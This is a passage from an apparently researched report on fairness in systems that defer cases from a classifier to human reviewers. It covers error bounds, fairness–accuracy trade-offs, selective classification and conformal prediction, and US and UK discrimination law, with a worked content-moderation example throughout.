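Post-processing's main weakness is that it depends on the probability estimates. Charusaie and Samadi prove that if a rule meets a single limit on held-out data, then with high probability it exceeds that limit on new cases by only a small margin, which shrinks as the held-out sample grows. Errors in the estimates add to this margin, so Charusaie and Samadi advise aiming for a stricter limit than the real one. Their guarantees don't cover several limits at once, so they don't apply to the worked case, which has both a budget and an error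 bound.

Their algorithm also uses the estimated probabilities, not the true labels, to check whether the held-out cases meet the limit. Suppose the platform estimates the moderators' error on group B's hard posts at 16% when it is really 26%. If the platform defers all those posts, group B's error is 15%, but the check still shows 10%. The platform would notice the gap only by comparing final decisions with true labels on a fresh sample.

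Charusaie and Samadi also criticise training-time methods that first label every training case "defer" or "don't defer". Suppose a set of posts look alike, and for a third of them only the moderator is right. Only that third is labelled "defer". If only the classifier is right about the rest, it should keep the whole set. If both are right about the rest, the moderator should get the whole set. The labels are the same in both situations, so they can't show which rule is better. The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the joint losses of Madras and colleagues or Keswani and colleagues, which use the classifier's and the experts' mistakes directly.

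Joint training keeps its advantage over post-processing when the classifier is too simple to do well on every kind of case, because post-processing can use only what the trained models can estimate.

The methods also differ in when they use a person's group. Keswani and colleagues use it only during training. Post-processing can work with the probability that a post comes from each group, but this loses some accuracy. Suppose 100 posts contain a phrase used mostly as an insult in group A and mostly as a joke in group B. Group A wrote 70 of them, including 56 violations, and group B wrote 30, including 3 violations. A rule that can't distinguish the groups makes 41 mistakes if it removes all the posts, 27 of them in group B, and 59 if it leaves them all up. A rule that uses the group can remove group A's posts and leave group B's up, which makes only 17 mistakes.

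### Group membership in US law

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, where people are treated differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more without sufficient justification. The main statutes cover employment, credit and housing, so they matter more to employers and lenders than to moderation platforms.

Thresholds that depend on the group are the clearest problem. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Unlawful employment practices* forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and specifically bans different cutoff scores on employment tests on those grounds. An employer could hardly defend a hiring test with thresholds of 55% for one race and 48.75% for another. An error bound may require only thresholds for human review that differ by group, which is further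 from the wording of that ban. But applicants would still go through a different procedure because of their race, and the probability estimates might use race as well.

Using the group only in training avoids separate thresholds, but it may still carry legal risk. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) imagine an employer who finds that a screening model selects white applicants more often than Black applicants. The employer retrains it on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. They warn that courts could treat either step as racial discrimination. Training for balanced error reweights the data the same way, although it aims to reduce errors rather than change how many people the employer selects from each group.

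The warning rests partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better than Black candidates, and the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who sued. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, goes further and treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The opinion does not bind courts. Banks and colleagues themselves think the Constitution should permit efforts to reduce racial inequality, and they note a narrower reading of *Ricci*, in which it mattered that candidates had already spent months preparing for the exam. On that reading, an employer who compares models before using any of them is in a stronger position. Among legal scholars, Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang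 expect courts to see most fairness methods as affirmative action, while Pauline Kim argues that correcting a model's bias need not classify anyone by race.

Disparate-impact law can give an organisation a reason to look for a fairer model. A plaintiff first shows that a practice has a disparate impact, and the defendant can then show that it serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which serves that need equally well with a smaller disparity. Such alternatives often exist because many models can be equally accurate overall but make different decisions about individuals and groups.

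Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show why measured accuracy and disparity aren't enough to establish that a model qualifies as a less discriminatory algorithm. A rule could select exactly the successful people in an old dataset and everyone in a new one. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but would be useless to a business. They conclude that courts must also judge whether a proposed model would reasonably be expected to work on future applicants. Finding a less discriminatory model is NP-hard in general, but in some of their tests, generating many models at random reduced disparity on new data without making the model less useful to the business.

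A minimax system may not qualify as a less discriminatory alternative. Researchers usually measure disparity by selection rates, so a system could lower the worst group's error without narrowing the gap that a court examines. The alternative must also be as effective as the original, and the Office of Legal Counsel includes cost in effectiveness. In the worked case, the 15% bound raises overall error from 7.6% to 8.2%, so a defendant could reject the resulting rule as less accurate.

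Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that algorithms make disparate impact easier to prove, because plaintiffs can rerun the same model and test alternatives. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court found no common practice behind thousands of managers' separate decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, a federal court described an AI screening system as a "unified policy". The advantage is only partial for a combined system, because a plaintiff could rerun the classifier and the deferral rule but not the judgements of the people who decided the deferred cases.

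The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its fair-lending rule, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Two nonprofit organisations are challenging the lending rule in a lawsuit filed on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

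Disparate impact remains part of federal employment and housing law. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep their own strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. A national lender may therefore have to look for disparities under state law while the federal government treats some ways of reducing them as discrimination.

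## What a lower worst-group error costs in overall accuracy

A tighter error bound protects the worst-off group but usually raises overall error. To choose a bound, the platform needs to know how fast overall error rises as the bound falls. In the running example, P1, P2 and P3 illustrate this trade-off simply. P4, which has 12% error for both groups, never helps here. The platform can also mix policies by drawing one at random for each post.

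### The price of each point of protection

| Error bound γ | Best policy | Error A | Error B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | P1 | 5% | 15% | 7.0% |
| 12% | P1 for a quarter of posts, P2 for the rest | 6.5% | 12% | 7.6% |
| 11% | P2 | 7% | 11% | 7.8% |
| 10.5% | P2 for half of posts, P3 for the rest | 8.25% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| 10% | P3 | 9.5% | 10% | 9.6% |

Lowering the bound on worst-group error from 15% to 11% raises overall error by 0.8 percentage points, or 0.2 for each point the bound drops. Lowering it from 11% to 10% raises overall error by another 1.8 points, nine times as much per point. Each of the first four one-point reductions prevents 20 mistakes in group B and causes 40 in group A, while the last prevents 20 in group B and causes 200 in group A.

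A bound of 11% is therefore right for any platform that would accept between two and ten extra mistakes in group A to prevent one in group B. People with quite different views on fairness could agree on it. If the curve had no sharp bend, the choice of γ would depend much more on exactly how many extra mistakes the platform would accept.

When policies can be mixed, each further cut in the bound on worst-group error reduces overall accuracy by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. Suppose instead that moving from 15% to 13% lost a lot of accuracy and moving from 13% to 11% lost little. The platform could then reach 13% by mixing the 15% and 11% policies equally, and the mixture would have higher overall accuracy than the original 13% policy. If a measured curve shows losses shrinking as the bound falls, either the training missed a better policy or the estimates are noisy.

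The platform should plot both groups' errors as well as the overall error, because between P1 and P3 overall error rises by 2.6 points while group A's error nearly doubles. The trained system's error rates may also differ from those at the chosen point. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* shows that in linear models, limited data can raise one group's error and lower the other's while the designer's weighted average hardly changes. The guaranteed limit on this deviation shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving the limit takes about four times as much data.

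### Balanced and skewed inputs

Some people would accept less accuracy in both groups to make their error rates more equal. Whether this ever makes sense depends on the information available to the algorithm. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, consider every pair of group errors that an algorithm can reach with given inputs. One pair dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap is no wider, and at least one of these three is strictly smaller. The undominated pairs form the fairness–accuracy frontier, which contains the best choice for anyone who prefers lower errors and smaller gaps, however they weigh the two.

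The shape of the frontier depends on each group's best point, the pair in which that group's error is lowest:

- inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error at its own best point;
- inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error at both best points.

If the platform can only use P1 to P4 and their mixtures, its inputs are skewed towards group A, because group A has the lower error both at its own best point, P1, and at group B's best point, P3. The frontier runs from P1 through P2 and P3 to P4. Between P3 and P4, group A's error rises by 2.5 points and group B's by 2, so the gap closes by half a point. (This assumes that the platform can't reverse some of group A's decisions.) Few people would want to raise both groups' errors to narrow the gap, but in one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, 31% of subjects chose payoffs that were more equal but worse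 for everyone.

Now suppose that group A's best point has error rates of 5% for A and 12% for B, and group B's best point has 11% for A and 6% for B. These inputs are balanced. The two groups' errors are equal somewhere between these points, say at 8%, and moving towards equality always lowers the worse-off group's error, so there is no reason to raise both groups' errors. The journal version, *Algorithm Design: A Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2026), concludes that fairness can justify higher errors in both groups only when inputs are skewed.

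Whether inputs are balanced or skewed also determines whether minimax error and equal error conflict. With two groups and balanced inputs, the best equal-error rule is also the minimax rule. If the lowest equal error is 8%, for example, no rule can have both errors below 8%. The designer could mix such a rule with the best point of whichever group had the higher error, lowering that group's error until the two were equal at some value below 8%, which contradicts 8% being the lowest equal error. With skewed inputs, the minimax rule is the disadvantaged group's best point, and equalizing the errors may require making both groups worse off.

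Inputs can be skewed because records are more accurate for one group, as medical data may be for richer patients. Liang and colleagues checked two healthcare datasets and found that one was skewed and the other was a borderline case of balance, in which both groups had the same error at their best points.

### Removing the group attribute

If the platform knew each author's group, it could apply P1 to group A's posts and P3 to group B's. Group A's error would be 5% and group B's would be 10%. Overall error would be 6%, lower than under any of the four policies, and the trade-off between overall and worst-group error would disappear. Liang and colleagues prove that when group is an input, every point on the frontier gives the worse-off group its lowest possible error, so the only remaining choice is whether to raise the other group's error for the sake of equality.

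They also study a regulator who controls the inputs while a firm that cares only about accuracy chooses the algorithm. The regulator can ban an input, make it coarser or add noise to it. If the other inputs are strictly balanced, banning the group attribute makes every regulator worse off, whatever their views on fairness. In the balanced example, an algorithm that used the attribute could reach error rates of 5% and 6%, or 6% for both groups, instead of 8% for both. With skewed inputs, some regulators lose nothing from a ban, such as one who prefers P3 to every other point, because P3 is on the frontier with or without the attribute.

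The argument assumes that the policy used for one group doesn't affect the policy used for the other. If P1 and P3 depend on the same moderators, using P1 for group A and P3 for group B may take more moderator hours than the platform has. Lenders also face a legal obstacle, because people commonly interpret the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as ruling out separate models for different groups.

### Two general results from 2026

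Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, describe the best possible trade-offs between a decision-maker's goals and many measures of fairness, including the welfare of the worst-off group. They assume yes-or-no decisions and known probabilities, and they allow every rule based on the recorded features, including rules that treat groups differently. Under these assumptions, the best rules compare a person's probability of success with thresholds that depend on the group. Some of these thresholds can be upper limits, so that the rule selects people with a lower chance of success over those with a higher one, for example when positive decisions must be equally reliable in every group.

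The frontier depends on the population and the goals, but not on how the system is built, so a court or regulator could use it to judge whether a fairer system was possible. If the decision-maker cares only about accuracy and fairness means minimising the worst group's error, the frontier shrinks to a single point, because choosing the more probable answer for each person minimises overall error and every group's error at once. A lender who profits only from applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying would still face a trade-off. The result leaves out what a human expert knows beyond the recorded features, and a system that uses this knowledge can do better than the frontier.

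Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves a lower bound on the overall error of any rule with a given ratio between the groups' errors. The proof assumes that even the best possible rule makes some mistakes in the harder group. If that rule has errors of 5% for group A and 10% for group B, its overall error is 6%, and any rule with equal errors has an overall error of at least 10%. For unequal errors the bound is loose. When group A's error is half of group B's, it gives 5%, but the true minimum is

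**10% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 6%**

The theorem applies only if the designer can choose from all possible rules. On the platform's menu, the policy with the lowest overall error is P1, which gives group B an error of 15%. Applied to this menu, the formula would imply that equal errors require an overall error of at least 15%, but P4 equalizes them with an overall error of 12%.

A second theorem concerns data without noise, where a perfect rule exists. Than shows that for every learning method, some distribution makes the expected ratio of one group's error to the other's at least 1/4, with a floor on the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero. This doesn't show that the groups' errors must differ, because a ratio of 1, which means equal errors, also satisfies the bound. Than nonetheless interprets the result as unavoidable disparity. If the floor is set to its maximum of 1, the ratio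 is just one group's error, and the theorem shows only that no method learns every distribution well.

### Measured trade-offs

Diana and colleagues drew some of the first such curves in 2021 by running their error-bound algorithm with many values of γ. They predicted violent crime in 1,594 US communities, grouped by each community's largest racial group. Minimax training lowered the highest group's mean squared error to just under 0.02, but the error for mostly white communities rose almost fourfold, from 0.005 to slightly below that of the other groups. In 8,760 hours of bike rental data from Seoul, requiring equal errors instead of minimax raised the error for autumn and winter and lowered it for no season.

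Their COMPAS curve, for 4,904 defendants, has much the same shape as the platform's. Lowering the cap on every group's false positive rate from 5% to zero raised overall error from 39% to 44%. With a cap of zero, the classifier can do little except predict that nobody will reoffend. The minimax rule's group errors ranged from 29.5% to 32.5%, so overall error without a cap was probably about 31%. If so, cutting the highest false positive rate from 37% to 5% raised overall error by about a quarter of a point for each point cut, compared with a whole point for each of the last five. All these figures except the bike results come only from training data, so they show what the algorithm can achieve on data it was fitted to, not the error rates a court would see.

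More recent work suggests that protecting the worst-off group can reduce overall accuracy less than these curves imply. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compared five ways of choosing a Pareto-efficient model and found that predictive performance was similar but fairness varied considerably. Minimax training was less stable on new cases than the paper's own method, which chooses group weights to suit a given fairness measure. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) found that accuracy and fairness could improve together in property tax assessments, and cites other projects that improved both by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data.

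These findings are compatible with the frontier because only systems already on it have to trade one group's accuracy for another's, and many trained systems are not on it. In the simulation by Keswani and colleagues, for example, minimax training also raised overall accuracy. Better data can move the frontier.

### When a team beats both its members

Human experts can also move the frontier, because they give the designer more rules to choose from. If the designer may still leave every case to the classifier, the option to defer to experts can't make the best available results worse. Any improvement depends on where the experts and the classifier make their mistakes.

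Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into kinds and assume that a team's loss on each kind lies between the human's and the algorithm's. The team can't beat both members overall if one of them is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if the human's judgement has the same weight on every kind. To beat both, the team has to rely more on the human where the human is better.

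In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease with an algorithm's help. The figures are average errors, measured in grades, and the two kinds of patient record are equally common. The doctors' judgement gets a quarter of the weight on the first kind and three quarters on the second.

| | Doctors alone | Algorithm alone | Doctors with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less uneven: first kind | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
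| Less uneven: second kind | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Less uneven: average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| More uneven: first kind | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| More uneven: second kind | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| More uneven: average | 0.75 | 0.50 | **0.45** |

The doctors and the algorithm have the same averages in both cases, but only the more uneven pair makes a team that beats the algorithm. When each member is very good at something the other does badly, relying on the right one reduces errors more. Each member has a gap between its error rates on its best and worst kinds of case, and Donahue and colleagues prove that the team's advantage over its better member is always smaller than the sum of the two gaps. A large advantage therefore requires at least one member to have a large gap. If the kinds of case correspond to protected groups, that member would treat the groups very unequally if it worked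 alone.

The benefits are uneven too. On the second kind of record, using the algorithm raises the doctors' error from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues say that whenever a team beats both members, at least one group does worse than with the human alone, but they prove only that at least one kind of case does not improve. If the doctors ignored the algorithm on the second kind, their error there would stay at 0.35 and nobody would be worse off.

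In group B's queue, for example, the combined system has a lower error rate than either the moderators or the classifier alone. Compared with moderators alone, it lowers the error on kept posts from 16% to 12%, while the error on deferred posts stays the same, so group B's overall error falls.

A human-algorithm team can have a wider gap between its best and worst kinds of case than either member has alone. In another of their examples, the gap is 0.80 for the human, 0.83 for the algorithm, and about 0.85 for the team. This can happen only if one member is better than the other on both the kind of case the team handles best and the kind it handles worst. A designer can check for this condition before deploying the system.

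### The cost of human time

More human review can lower the worst-group error without the loss of overall accuracy that would otherwise follow. In the earlier example with a human budget, each group has 1,000 hard posts. A moderator reduces the chance of a mistake on these posts by 32 percentage points in group A and by 20 in group B. Moderators do slightly worse than the classifier on easy posts.

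| Posts reviewed | Lowest overall error | Worst group at that point | Overall error with worst group at 10% | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | 20% | impossible | – |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 20% | 8.8% | 1.2 points |
| 1,500 | 6.6% | 15% | 7.2% | 0.6 points |
| 2,000 | 5.6% | 10% | 5.6% | 0 |

With 1,000 reviews, halving group B's error adds 1.2 percentage points to overall error. The platform could avoid that increase by reviewing 375 more of group A's hard posts, which would prevent 120 mistakes and take 12.5 hours at two minutes a post. Group A's error would still rise from 4.5% to 7%, and preventing both increases would take 1,000 extra reviews.

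If the platform can put a price on mistakes, a review is worth paying for when

**reduction in the chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of a review**

Reviewing group B's hard posts is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than five times as much as a review. For group A's hard posts, the threshold is about three times. A platform that looked only at this sum might therefore stop reviewing group B's posts first, even though group B has the higher error. Under balanced error, a mistake in group B counts four times as much as one in group A, which reverses the order. Reviewing the easy posts is never worthwhile, because the moderators would add mistakes.

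### When the model is better on average by a wide margin

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

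With such a difference, deferral can raise accuracy much less. If the physicians were as likely to be right on the hard cases that the system misses as on the others, they would solve 36% of the remaining 17%, or about six cases in every hundred. A perfect deferral rule would then raise accuracy from 83% to 89%, but no real rule can identify exactly when the system is wrong. Deferring a random tenth of the cases would lower accuracy by 4.7 points. The system was also cheaper, with costs between a third and a half of the physicians', according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report.

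The same report notes that the study left out the specialists and multidisciplinary teams who normally handle hard cases. A hospital might therefore still gain by deferring some cases to a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. The averages also don't show whether physicians do better for some group of patients. The system could miss most diagnoses in a group that made up 5% of patients and still have an overall accuracy above 80%. In that case, physicians who knew the group well could greatly reduce the worst-group error.

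## Who is sent to human review

Two groups can have the same error rate even though people decide far more of one group's cases. Suppose the platform defers 10% of group A's posts to moderators. The classifier is wrong on 7% of the posts it keeps and the moderators are wrong on 17% of theirs, so group A's error rate is 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 17% = 8%. In group B, the platform defers 25% of posts, the classifier is wrong on 4% and the moderators on 20%, so the error rate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. The two groups are equal under any criterion based on group error rates, but 25% of group B's posts wait for a moderator, compared with 10% of group A's.

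A fairness report should give each group's deferral rate beside its error rate. Tasar (2025), in *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off*, describes deferral as protection when reviewers catch the classifier's mistakes, and as a burden when it brings delay, extra paperwork or a prejudiced reviewer. Because of a delay, a loan applicant may miss a temporary interest rate, or a job applicant may be approved after the employer has filled the post.

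Under P1, the platform's current policy, deferral on balance protects group B, at least from errors. As calculated earlier, cutting the group's deferral rate to 10% would raise its error rate from 15% to 17.4%. The platform could instead raise group A's deferral rate to 25%, but that would require 1,200 more reviews, many of easy posts on which moderators may do worse than the classifier.

A difference in deferral rates is justified if review prevents enough mistakes to be worth the wait and the platform has no better way of preventing them. It is hard to justify if moderators are no more accurate than the classifier on the deferred posts, or if the classifier is uncertain only because its developers collected too few posts in group B's dialect and could collect more.

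### Deferral by confidence

Many systems use selective classification, which defers cases when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that this often widens the accuracy gap between groups, even though the classifier makes more mistakes on the worse-off group and deferral could therefore help that group most.

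They trained standard models on five datasets in which an attribute usually goes with the label but doesn't determine it:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos) | hair colour | gender |
| Waterbirds (photos) | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | fluid around the lung | a support device, such as a chest tube |
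| CivilComments (online comments) | toxicity | a mention of Christianity |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | whether one sentence follows from the other | negation words |

Each combination of label and attribute formed a group, and the models were not given these groups. Most of them are not protected groups, but errors on them can matter just as much. A model that learns to look for chest tubes may miss patients who have fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

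As the models abstained on more cases, their average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%. The worst group's error rate was 1.5 times the second-worst group's before abstention and five times afterward. The worst group's accuracy fell on CelebA, and on the other three datasets it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

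Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when the prediction is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the model abstains on every case whose margin lies between −τ and τ. Accuracy on the kept cases is then

**share with margin ≥ τ / (share with margin ≥ τ + share with margin ≤ −τ)**

Suppose that three groups' margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages, and that the threshold is 1.

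| | Average margin 1 | Average margin 0.25 | Average margin −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no deferral | 84% | 60% | 40% |
| Share of cases deferred | 48% | 67% | 67% |
| Accuracy on kept cases | 96% | 68% | 32% |
| Share of the classifier's mistakes that reach a person | 86% | 74% | 62% |

Jones and colleagues prove that raising the threshold always improves accuracy on the kept cases if that accuracy starts above 50%, and always worsens it if it starts below. The result holds for any distribution of margins that is symmetric and left-log-concave, which means that the logarithm of its cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean. Normal distributions meet both conditions.

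As people take over more cases, the classifier can only make fewer mistakes, even if its accuracy on the cases it keeps falls. The harm comes from which mistakes reach human reviewers. In the last column, people receive 67% of the group's cases but only 62% of the classifier's mistakes, so choosing the same number of cases at random would have caught more mistakes on average. Many of the group's cases are deferred, but the group gets less correction in return than the first group does.

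Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but distributes them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst groups. The researchers also prove that if the groups' margin distributions have the same log-concave shape and the worst group's is shifted lower, that group does no better than it would under the hypothetical classifier at any threshold.

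The remedy they tested, a form of minimax training, gave the groups similar accuracy before any abstention. Abstaining then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Training the classifier this way can therefore help even if the platform later defers by confidence alone, but the developers need to know the groups during training. The study measured only the cases the classifier kept, so it doesn't show how the combined system's errors would change once people had decided the rest.

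### Fairer abstention since 2020

Some later methods consider fairness when choosing which cases to abstain on. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders and colleagues (2024) compared a method that rejects only uncertain predictions with one that also rejects predictions that appear discriminatory. In one test, the first method lowered the false negative rate for white men and raised it for everyone else. Among the cases the classifier kept, the second method made false negative, false positive and positive decision rates nearly equal across groups when the designer allowed enough fairness-based rejections. It also gives reviewers an explanation for each of those rejections.

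*Fair Classifiers That Abstain Without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2024) caps each group's abstention rate and requires that no group's accuracy fall below the original classifier's. Its method finds the best abstentions on training data, where the true labels are known, and then trains a second model to imitate them. It can also reverse some predictions. On three datasets, it generally reduced disparities more than two earlier methods and lost less accuracy, though some groups' accuracy fell slightly on new cases. Adding a requirement that abstention rates be similar across groups raises the overall error.

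Their measure of demographic parity can understate the gap between groups because it counts an abstention as a non-positive decision. If a classifier accepts 30% of one group and 70% of another, and then abstains on a tenth of the second group, all of whom it would have accepted, the measured gap falls from 40 points to 30. If human reviewers accept all those people, the gap returns to 40.

Changing how the system measures confidence can also even out deferral rates, but not reliably. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) proves that a model answers the same share of every group at every threshold only if its confidence score is independent of group. The paper tests three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions, using a threshold meant to let the model answer 80% of images. On Waterbirds, when confidence was the difference between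 the two highest class scores, the share answered in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points below the overall share. Using the highest score alone reduced this gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the error on answered images by about 2 points.

On NICO++, a dataset of objects in six kinds of surroundings, the same change raised the error in the worst surroundings by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one model, the change also did no better than adding random noise to the original score. This comparison with noise is worth repeating in other studies, because a designer can make any score treat groups evenly by making it random enough.

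*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) studies models that predict a number instead of a category. It proves that if a model's features capture everything that group membership reveals about the outcome, every group's error falls as the model abstains more. Few datasets are likely to meet that condition exactly. In one comparison in *FairlyUncertain*, methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures.

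### Equal coverage or equal deferral

Conformal prediction is another way to decide which cases people see. It gives a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The platform takes posts with known labels and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. It then finds a threshold at or above about 90% of these scores. For a new post, the set includes every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, posts with a violation probability between 30% and 70% get both labels, and the platform sends them to human review.

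Coverage is the share of cases whose set contains the true label. The 90% guarantee holds only for the groups combined, so coverage could be 92% in group A and 82% in group B. Mondrian conformal prediction finds a separate threshold for each group so that each reaches 90%. Group B's threshold might rise to 0.8, which defers posts between 20% and 80%, while group A's falls to 0.65, which defers only those between 35% and 65%. This equalizes coverage but widens the gap in deferral rates.

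Tasar compared shared and separate thresholds on six datasets and found that separate thresholds widened the deferral gap in every one. The six gaps average 4.0 points with a shared threshold and 10.8 with separate ones, though Tasar's own summary gives 5.2 and 12.5. The coverage gap narrowed in only two datasets, stayed the same in one and grew in three. On German credit records, the system deferred 39% of one group and 14% of the other, though the test set had only 200 people.

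Tasar claims, by analogy with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, that equal coverage and equal deferral are incompatible when base rates differ. The claim applies to methods that compare a score with a threshold, and it assumes that the classifier's probabilities have a similar spread in both groups. Tasar argues that the group that is harder to classify needs a looser threshold to reach the same coverage, so more of its prediction sets contain both labels.

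This conflict arises when one group is harder to classify, and different base rates alone don't produce it. Suppose that a fifth of each group's posts are ambiguous, with violation probabilities spread in the same way around 50%, and that the classifier labels the rest correctly with full confidence. If group A's clear posts are all harmless and some of group B's are violations, the base rates can be 10% and 25%, yet one threshold gives both groups the same coverage and deferral rate. Tasar's data also suggest this. The base rates differed by 14.5 points in a US income survey and by 3.1 points in Taiwanese credit records, but the deferral gap grew by only 2.0 points in the survey and by 4.3 in the credit records.

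Equal coverage is also a questionable goal for a deferral system. A set with both labels always contains the truth, so with two labels and no empty sets,

**coverage = 1 − (1 − d) × k**

where d is the deferral rate and k the classifier's error on kept cases. Equal coverage therefore equalises only the classifier's part of the group error formula and ignores the moderators' mistakes. A platform that cares about group error would do better to limit it directly.

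In randomised trials, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave people conformal prediction sets as advice, as reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*. The sets improved people's accuracy more on some groups than on others, and equalising coverage across groups increased these differences. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising average set sizes instead, which is also a goal of *Beyond Procedure* (2026). With two labels and no empty sets, the average set size is 1 plus the deferral rate, so groups with equal average set sizes have equal deferral rates.

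### An almost even split by gender

Deferring uncertain predictions does not always send one protected group to human review more often than others. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, tested models that predict whether a pupil will answer a mathematics question correctly. They ran each model many times with random parts switched off, and deferred to a teacher the 20% of predictions that varied most. Accuracy on the rest rose by 2.3 to 3.0 points. Across three models and 1,493 pupils, deferral rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender were all between 19% and 22%.

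The rates rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5–8 to 22–29% in years 9–11. Mitton and colleagues don't consider this unfair, because older pupils probably face harder questions. That explanation should be tested directly, because their models were more certain on harder questions by a related measure of uncertainty, since they could confidently predict failure there.

The weakest quarter of pupils had the lowest deferral rate, 16–17%, which Mitton and colleagues count in the method's favour. But if the model confidently and wrongly predicts that a weak pupil will fail, a teacher is less likely to notice the mistake when the deferral rate is low. Mitton and colleagues also warn that confident predictions of failure could harm pupils. The study involved no teachers' decisions, so it can't show whether the deferred pupils would have benefited from a teacher's review.

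### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ask whether deferral based on a model's uncertainty could violate the UK's Equality Act 2010. They compare two designs in which a person makes every decision and a model provides predictions. One withholds uncertain predictions, so the person decides those cases unaided. The other shows every prediction and adds a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. Their examples are consumer loans and predictions of reoffending.

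They think that a claim of direct discrimination would probably fail against either design, because uncertainty depends on data quality, sample size and other factors, so its link with race or sex is too loose. A claim of indirect discrimination is more likely to succeed. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

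Withholding predictions creates two procedures, and loan applicants from groups with thin credit records end up more often in the slower and less consistent one. Reducing mistakes is a legitimate aim, but the lender must show that withholding predictions achieves it and that no less discriminatory alternative would. The alternatives Sargeant and colleagues list are recalibrating the model, using different thresholds for different groups, and the yellow flag. Group thresholds could create a legal problem because they treat people differently on the basis of a protected characteristic, and UK law allows almost no justification for direct discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues find the yellow flag legally safer because everyone goes through the same procedure and the person deciding keeps the model's information.

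Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether the flag improves decisions. A loan officer may follow the model anyway, or may take the flag as a reason to refuse an applicant whom the model would have accepted. If officers do this more often to members of protected groups, the flag harms the people it was meant to help. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already better off. They recommend recording each flag and the reasons for each decision, and call for studies of whether flags change override rates differently across groups.

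The objection to using two procedures also seems to apply to ordinary deferral, where no person sees the cases the classifier decides. Showing moderators the classifier's prediction on deferred posts would preserve the information, but those posts would still be in a separate queue.

British public bodies have a further duty to look for such disparities. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty by not investigating whether its facial recognition software was biased, although nobody had proved that it was. But since a 2025 reform, the safeguards for automated decisions in UK data law don't apply if a person is meaningfully involved. Sargeant and colleagues fear that this encourages firms to add a reviewer who merely approves the output.

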